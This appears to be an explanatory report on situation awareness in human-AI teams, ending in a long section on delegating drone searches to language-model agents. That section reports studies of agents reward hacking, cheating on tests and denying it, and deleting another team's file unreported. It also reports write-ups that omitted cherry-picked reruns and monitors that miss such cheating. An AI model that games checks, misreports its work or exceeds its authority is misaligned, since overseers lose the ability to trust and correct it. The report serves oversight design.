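Designers usually care about awareness because they expect it to improve performance, and Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis supports that expectation. It reports average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

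Bakdash and colleagues found a serious flaw in these averages. Endsley had included only results that were statistically significant or close to it, because not every kind of awareness matters to every measure of performance. That is a reasonable expectation, but a researcher has to decide which kinds matter before seeing the results. Otherwise the averages exclude weak results just because they are weak.

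The critics went back to 38 of the 46 papers and found 241 reported correlations, 124 of which the significance filter had excluded. The average correlation was 0.29 across all 241, compared with 0.46 for the filtered results. The critics also calculated how easily a paper could count as a success under Endsley's scoring, which required only one significant result. With a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants (the median), a single test has a 41 per cent chance of being significant. If a paper reports three independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant rises to 79 per cent.

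A meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measured awareness and performance, though individual results could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. At the average, differences in awareness account for about 7 per cent of the differences in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, describes the relationship as positive and moderate. It also found that awareness depended more on the type of task than on any other influence it examined, so a good score on one task may be a poor guide to awareness on another.

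The average may be modest partly because each gain in awareness helps less than the one before. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, tested 39 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots who flew in groups of four. Groups with more accurate awareness lost fewer aircraft and shot down more enemy aircraft, but most of the benefit came from the first improvements in accuracy. A study that fits a straight line to a curve like this will underestimate the relationship, especially if its teams are all fairly good. Winning may also improve awareness, because a winning group can control the fight and so follow it more easily.

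Bakdash concludes that a design which improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and the evidence supports this. A rise in SAGAT scores doesn't prove that a team has become safer, so a designer has to measure performance as well. The SAGAT questions are still useful for finding out why a team did badly. For example, a late rescue could come from a slow drone or from a coordinator who was looking at the wrong sector.

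### Does awareness belong to people at all?

Some researchers would attribute the modest correlations to testing the wrong thing. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and others argue for distributed SA, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and displays. Nobody in a complex job knows everything, but the system works if the right information reaches the right place in time. One member, human or machine, can also make up for a lapse in another. On this view, a tester who blanks the screens removes part of the system and measures only what remains.

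Distributed SA suits human-machine teams well because much of what such a team knows is in software. It also discourages blaming an accident on an operator who "lost" awareness. The McCain's consoles showed which station had the steering, so the information was on the bridge. Distributed SA leads investigators to ask why it never got from the screen to the helmsman, which helps a designer more than judging the helmsman does.

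The awareness of a whole system is hard to test. Salmon and Stanton's group draws networks of the facts in use during a task and the links between them. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few tools for measuring awareness at this level, and most work of this kind models it without scoring it. To establish that a fact failed to reach a helmsman, for example, a tester also has to find out what the helmsman knew. The tester can use the network to decide where information has to arrive, then ask questions to check whether it did.

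Nancy Cooke and Jamie Gorman, in their theory of interactive team cognition, hold instead that a team's thinking consists of what its members do together, mainly how they communicate and coordinate. Two crews could know the same facts, and one could still fail because its members passed them on too late. Gorman and colleagues write that team awareness is "beyond the scope of adding up operators' private awareness". They measure it by giving the team a "roadblock", such as a failed radio link, and observing whether the members notice it, tell each other and get around it in time. This method doesn't require a freeze, but it can't measure team awareness during routine work, when there is no roadblock.

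The best evidence for their approach comes from the drone-crew experiments in which a program piloted the drone and failed to anticipate what its human teammates, a navigator and a photographer, needed to know. McNeese and colleagues (2018) compared ten of these crews with ten that had an inexperienced human pilot and ten in which an experimenter who knew the job well flew the drone. Crews with the program did as well on the overall mission as those with a novice, but dealt with individual targets less efficiently. The crews with the experienced pilot did better than both.

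The National Academies committee attributes the crews' delays on targets to that lapse in coordination. A freeze could easily miss the lapse. Once a photographer has asked for the altitude and received it, he or she has lost time but knows as much as a photographer whose pilot offered it unprompted, and both would answer a question about it correctly.

The overall mission score was too coarse to reveal the problem, so these experiments need other measures. A tester can count how many facts members offer before anyone asks, and time how long each target takes from its appearance to a usable photograph. Timing should also show whether a remedy works. The committee reports that a synthetic teammate could subtly coach its crew by setting an example of good coordination, and that similar coaching improved teamwork in mock resuscitation exercises.

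Interactive team cognition is less convincing as a complete replacement for asking team members what they know. A crew can pass on a false report promptly and smoothly, and a tester who scored only the communication would give the crew a perfect score. The two members who both thought the wood was well searched had no reason to discuss it. To catch errors like theirs, a tester needs to know the true state of the search as well as who said what.

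### A test plan

The plan below combines questions, performance and observation. Each of these has some support, but nobody has tested this combination.

The test should include several crews of people who do the job, and they should practice first. Forty answers from one coordinator are evidence about only that coordinator, even if the percentages look precise. Bakdash and colleagues found ten papers that treated repeated answers from the same people as though each came from a different person, which can make a result look far more certain than it is. To compare two displays, researchers should calculate a score for each crew on each display and vary which display comes first.

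The evaluator then holds two kinds of session. In the question sessions, the evaluator freezes the simulation five times and asks about 12 items, for example the eight shared ones and four that only the coordinator needs. In the event sessions, the evaluator lets the search run normally for a long time without freezing it, then introduces a failure or a change of goal without warning. Keeping the two apart prevents a question from alerting the coordinator to what is about to go wrong.

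| Unannounced event | What it tests | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The software loses the helicopter's position and raises an alert | A handover under time pressure | Time until the coordinator's order takes effect, compared with the warning time |
| Mist dulls a camera, but the software keeps counting sectors as searched | A false picture that both members share | Whether anyone questions the coverage, when, and what prompted it |
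| Another workstation takes control of drone 3 | Knowledge of who has control | What the coordinator does first when the drone ignores an order |
| The coordinator learns by radio of a new phone signal from the walker | Whether a change of goal reaches the machine | Time until the software's search priorities change |
| The coordinator moves the search area, and the software drops a height limit | Whether anyone notices what didn't carry over | Whether someone restores the limit before a drone breaks it |

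At least some of the failures must be in the automation itself, unlike the broken valve in the disputed nuclear experiment. Failures that trigger no alarm matter most, because an alarm would show the coordinator where to look.

Only the first failure in a simulation will fully surprise a crew. After that, people start watching for the next one and respond faster than they would at work. With ten crews, each of the five events could come first for two crews. It is fair to tell everyone beforehand that the simulation may include faults, as long as nobody knows which ones or when.

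The tester should decide before the first session what counts as a failure. A high total score shouldn't make up for an error that could kill someone. The tester might require every crew to be right about the helicopter's airspace at every freeze, and might judge the handover by the slowest crew, since an average can hide the one that ran out of time. In question sessions, the tester should investigate any item on which both members gave the same wrong answer, even if it happened only once.

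Once a crew has finished all its sessions, researchers can replay the recordings of the event sessions with them, as Harris and colleagues do with pilots, and ask what each person believed at the key moments. This may uncover shared mistakes that no question covered. The replay should wait until then because people who have seen how the mist fooled the software will look for mist in their next session.

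## Delegating to AI agents that plan their own work

The test plan relies on software that a tester can inspect. The drone planner holds a target, a list of limits and a route, and a tester can run a copy of it forward to see where each drone will go. A language-model agent gives the tester less to inspect. Its language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) picks a step, uses other software to carry it out, reads the result and picks the next step.

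Suppose a rescue service puts an AI agent in charge of its drones. The coordinator types, "Find the walker before dark, and search the riverbank thoroughly." The agent draws up a plan, changes it when the wind rises, and three hours later writes, "I searched the riverbank thoroughly and found no sign of the walker."

### What the coordinator can no longer look up

In the old software, "thoroughly" could be a setting that meant two passes. With the agent, the meaning depends on how the model interprets the word in that session, and the coordinator can learn that meaning only by asking or watching the drones. The coordinator also couldn't have approved the whole plan at the start, because much of it did not exist yet.

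Agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to OpenAI figures reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A person presumably has to step in on many of the others after the agent has done the thinking for a long time. Operators who are out of the loop are badly placed to do that.

The agent's closing message is a bigger change because the display now shows a sentence the agent composed about its own work, instead of coverage figures that software calculated from flight records.

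*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* sorts these problems into three kinds of uncertainty. Trajectory uncertainty is about what the agent will do during a task. Epistemic uncertainty is about whether good evidence supports its statements. Regime uncertainty is about whether the same agent will behave the same way next time, since its model, instructions, tools and memory can change. Older automation had some of each, but its designers had fixed the range of actions and the rules for choosing among them.

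Testing projection also becomes harder. A language model can act differently each time it starts from the same point, so running a single copy forward no longer gives the right answer. *Visioning* suggests comparing the range of futures that the person and the agent expect. For example, a tester might run ten copies of the agent. If seven send the drones back along the river and three send them to the ridge, a coordinator who says "probably the river" is right, and one who is certain of the river is overconfident.

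### Can shared awareness backfire?

In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) called shared situation awareness (SA) crucial to successful collaboration and expected continuous feedback to keep it current. A year later, in *Visioning*, the same four researchers argue that these processes can have the opposite of their intended effects with AI agents. They offer no new data, so their three-step argument depends on its logic and on other people's evidence.

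**Agreement can rest on weak knowledge.** People treat fluent, coherent writing as a sign of competence, and an agent writes fluently whether or not it has support for its claims. The coordinator and the agent may therefore agree that the river is clear when neither has good grounds. This danger is an odd objection to shared SA, because Endsley and Jones's account already includes it as the shared incorrect picture. But the agent does make the error harder to catch, because the coordinator gets both the claim and the evidence for it from the agent's summary.

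**Repeated updating can widen the gap between a person and an agent.** The agent revises its plan faster than the person can follow, and its early choices rule out later ones. The person's corrections also respond to what the agent has already shown, so the agent learns partly from its own output. Most of the evidence for this is indirect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see a record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. A shared record can evidently spread bad methods as well as correct ones. But those teams consisted of agents, so the result doesn't show that the gap between people and agents widens in general.

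**Shared awareness can coexist with lost oversight.** A supervisor may know the state of the task, and agree with the agent about it, without knowing that the agent has changed how it makes decisions. *Visioning* calls this "oversight decoupling". For example, if the agent starts skipping second passes to save battery, the coordinator may not know about the change even though they both still agree on where every drone is. This is an objection only if SA means awareness of the task. Endsley's later scheme also includes awareness of the agent and of the teamwork, and a coordinator who has missed the new battery policy lacks awareness of the agent. The warning is still useful for anyone writing questions to test SA, because a tester who asked only about drones and sectors would record perfect agreement.

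Under any definition of awareness, a coordinator can understand exactly what the agent is doing and still have no way to stop it in time. Somebody has to separately build in the authority to stop it.

### When the plan outlives the situation

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, Microsoft Research, November 2026) is about what happens to goals and plans after a team writes them down. Agents commonly take their instructions from stored files. If a file still lists "river first" after a new phone signal comes in, the agent will send the drones to the wrong place, even if it reads the file correctly.

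They propose that designers aim for "coordination continuity", meaning that the people and agents keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. This requires storing the goals, plans and roles, but the team also needs to know each item's present status, such as whether a goal is current or a plan has been superseded, and needs ways to question and change that status. The researchers expect teams to cycle through building a shared basis, acting on it, drifting apart and rebuilding it. They would concentrate the rebuilding at "consequential moments", when somebody is about to act on an item of doubtful status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. In the search, sending the ground team across a river is such a moment, while moving a drone between two sectors rarely is.

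The evidence comes from three small cases. The first followed four members of a scientific team who used agents to analyse biological data. Before any analysis, the agent asked the team questions one at a time. Three members gave three different answers to one question, and they had not realised that they disagreed. But much of the discussion that settled such differences never reached the agent's instructions. In the second case, seven members of a machine-learning research team said that their interpretations drifted apart between meetings, and that agents made this worse by producing more work than any one person could follow. This team's problem was that it updated too seldom. Its meetings brought the interpretations back together, which counts against the idea that updating usually widens a gap.

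The third case was the researchers' own workplace, where stored goals became outdated while new thinking accumulated in 186 meeting transcripts. These accounts make the problem believable, but they can't show that the proposed remedy works, and the researchers say that nobody has tested the framework on new cases.

### Shared goals: the wording and the purpose

An agent can do what an instruction says and still defeat the reason for giving it. One form of this is reward hacking, which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The drone software that made one quick pass along the river had a milder version of this fault. Its designers had chosen its measure of success and could have replaced that measure, whereas an agent can find its own shortcut during the task.

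The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The company tests each model in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

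In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Any colleague would have understood that the purpose was to keep the store useful to the people who depended on it, even though the instruction didn't state this purpose.

Even low rates of cheating add up over many jobs. Suppose a rescue service gives an agent 20 jobs, each as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios and independent of the others. The chance that it cheats at least once is about 15 per cent at a rate of 0.8 per cent, and 57 per cent at 4.1 per cent, the rate for Claude Opus 5.5. The confidence interval for that second rate runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Real jobs may also offer fewer shortcuts than scenarios that Gray Swan designed to reveal them.

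Users complain more often about overeager agents than about agents that cheat. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. Software labelled 43 per cent of them as overeagerness, 17 per cent as destructive actions and 6 per cent as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so the figures are weak evidence of how common misbehaviour is. They suggest that a specification should cover the agent's limits as fully as its target. For example, an agent with the right target exceeds its authority if it flies two extra sectors to be helpful and crosses the helicopter's airspace on the way.

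The wording of the instruction also matters. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate do it. A coordinator who tells an agent that a sector counts as finished when the map turns green gives it a reason to turn the map green without finishing the work. It is better to state the purpose and hide at least one check from the agent. Forbidding particular shortcuts covers only those that somebody has thought of.

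### Transparent delegation: reports that the agent writes about itself

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, reports a test of whether agents could do a piece of AI research from start to finish. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training. The test compared their techniques with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

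On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. That fell to 15 per cent after Epoch accounted for the technique's slower training and excluded gains outside the task's scope. Fable 5's technique produced no gain, although its write-up claimed an improvement.

Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so picking the best run can make a useless method look good. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true score. Both agents acknowledged in their working notes that the reruns would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its final write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in passing for some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its own.

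Owen and Bye found that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". Each described its method in detail but omitted that the method did little or came from earlier work. The researchers couldn't tell whether the omissions reflected deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The cause makes little difference to the person who delegated the work, since either way a display that faithfully reproduced the write-up would have met most transparency requirements and still misled them. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably memorised, but did not mention the source.

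Asking an agent whether it cheated may not get an honest answer. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Why self-reports need an independent check

A report is informative to the extent that it would have been different if the work had gone badly. Suppose an agent really finishes 80 per cent of its searches properly. It reports "searched thoroughly" after every good search and after 90 per cent of the bad ones. A coordinator who reads that sentence can raise the probability of a good search only from 80 to about 82 per cent. Now suppose the coordinator looks at the flight records instead, using a check that passes 95 per cent of good searches and 20 per cent of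 bad ones. A pass raises the probability to 95 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

The flight records help because the agent did not write them. If the agent takes "thoroughly" to mean one pass, it will search once and sincerely report that the search was thorough. The drones' recorded positions, heights and camera angles don't depend on how the agent interprets the word. The agent must not be able to edit these records before they reach the coordinator.

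Having a second AI model read the agent's working notes takes little effort, but it is a weaker check. Efroni warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to search records of past tests for cheating and had people confirm each case, but it cautions that the tool may have missed others. Efroni plants shortcuts in the test tasks so that a program can detect with certainty when an agent uses one. A rescue team could do something similar in training by hiding a heated dummy in the woods. If the agent reports that it searched the woods thoroughly but hasn't found the dummy, the team can spot the problem without interpreting the agent's notes.

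Some work is hard to check by any method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents have made progress on tasks whose success is easy to verify, but that tests of such tasks miss much of what research involves. In the same way, a coordinator can verify that a drone flew over a wood, but whether that was the right place to look is a matter of judgment. The agent's reasons for choosing the wood give the coordinator an argument to consider and dispute, but they are weak evidence that the choice was right.

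Checking also uses up some of the time that delegation saves. Epoch's researchers had to check every result, which they say undercuts the value of using AI for research. A team that can't check everything could check every claim that leads to an irreversible step and a random sample of the rest. The team should keep sampling even when it finds nothing wrong, because the automation conundrum applies to checking as much as to monitoring.

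### What a model update does to the operator's knowledge

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied people who decided when to accept an AI's recommendations and learned from experience where it tended to go wrong. An update that made the AI more accurate could make the team perform worse if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust the AI.

Suppose the old drone software misjudges 20 of every 100 warm shapes, all of them under trees. The coordinator knows this, checks the shapes under trees and catches 18 of the mistakes, which leaves two. The new version misjudges only 12, four under trees and eight on rocks that the sun has warmed. The coordinator still checks only under the trees, so catches all four mistakes there but misses the eight on the rocks. The team's errors rise from two to eight, even though the software makes 40 per cent fewer.

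That experiment used an AI that gave one recommendation at a time. An agent has more behaviour for an operator to learn, and more of it can change. Gray Swan's results show how quickly that knowledge can go out of date. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, and its Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent. The newer models cheated less, but an operator who had worked out which jobs the old model tended to cheat on would have to do so again, and the average rate doesn't show whether the remaining cheats occur on the same jobs.

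An agent's behaviour can also change without an update. Vaid's agents differed only in their earlier experience. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An operator who knows the model's name and version may therefore not know how a particular agent will behave.

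None of these newer results includes a measurement of what operators expected, so the damage to their mental models is an inference, but it is strong enough to act on. A rescue service can refuse updates during a search, show the agent's version on the display, and clear its memory of earlier jobs when that memory isn't needed. After each update, the service can rerun a fixed set of old cases and tell the coordinator which answers changed, because a single accuracy score would hide errors like the eight warm rocks.

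### Plan previews, approval points and progress displays

If an agent plans at run time, an obvious remedy is to show the person the plan before the agent acts. Gaole He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The approach worked well when the plan was good and the person stayed involved during execution, but people easily trusted plausible but wrong plans.

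A preview shows the coordinator what the agent intends but doesn't make the coordinator examine it. The scientific team's questions did more to get plans examined, because members had to supply their own answers. The team's rule was "plan, question, question, final plan, then go on". For the search, the agent could ask, "If the light is failing and I have covered the river once, should I search it again or start on the ridge?" The coordinator would have to think about priorities to answer this, but could approve a ten-step plan without thinking. Such questions take time, so the agent should ask only those whose answers would change the plan.

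Approval points have a similar weakness. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, so they seem to have replaced routine approval with watching and stepping in, rather than become complacent. Usage figures can't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. People who like the agent are also more likely to become experienced users, so the differences between the groups may partly reflect who kept using it.

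An agent that asks for approval at every step will probably train its user to approve without checking. *Visioning* would require approval only before the agent extends the plan beyond its original scope, commits resources irreversibly, or passes part of the job to an outside system. Lindley and colleagues add transfers of responsibility. Both lists are proposals, but they match the earlier advice to put checks where the coordinator's decision could change the plan. The approval request should include evidence from outside the agent. For example, the request "Riverbank clear, move all drones to the ridge?" should appear beside the flight record.

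Progress displays have the least evidence behind them. Lindley and colleagues' own workplace kept records of nearly everything, but its members still had trouble telling which goals were current. For a long job, a useful display would probably show what has changed since the coordinator last looked, which goal the agent is now pursuing, and which statements come from the agent rather than from instruments. A simple label such as "agent's account" beside a sentence would help the coordinator judge how far to rely on it.

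### Which older findings carry over

Researchers have retested some older human-factors findings with language models. Lindley and colleagues cite Shaikh and others (2024), who found that language models tried less often than people to establish that they and their partners understood each other. They also cite Gloaguen and others (2026), who gave agents files of background information and found that this raised running costs without generally improving success. The table compares the older findings with the studies in this section.

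| Older finding | Evidence with language-model agents | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are poor at maintaining common ground | Language models did less than people to check understanding | Retested, and it held for 2024 models |
| Supplying more shared information doesn't guarantee shared awareness | Background files didn't generally help; teams drifted apart despite shared records | Retested in part, without measuring SA |
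| People can accept poor advice that looks sound | People trusted plausible but faulty plans | Retested in a simulation |
| People monitor reliable automation less | Experienced users approved fewer actions but interrupted more | Mixed |
| Updates can make a person's mental model wrong | Behaviour changed between versions and with experience | The change is measured, its effect on operators assumed |
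| More automation slows recovery after a failure | None of these studies timed it | Assumed |
| People keep better track of handovers they choose | None of these studies compared the two | Assumed |
| Showing uncertainty helps people reject bad advice | None of these studies tested it | Assumed, and doubtful if the agent reports its own uncertainty |

The assumption about recovery is the weakest. In most of the older experiments, the automation failed at a definite moment and the researchers timed the response. An agent that reruns a test until the score looks good, or searches a wood once and reports a thorough search, may never visibly fail, so the coordinator receives a finished report and has no event to respond to. A tester could measure recovery in such cases by having the agent submit a confident report that the flight records contradict, then recording whether the coordinator opens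 the records before sending the ground team elsewhere.
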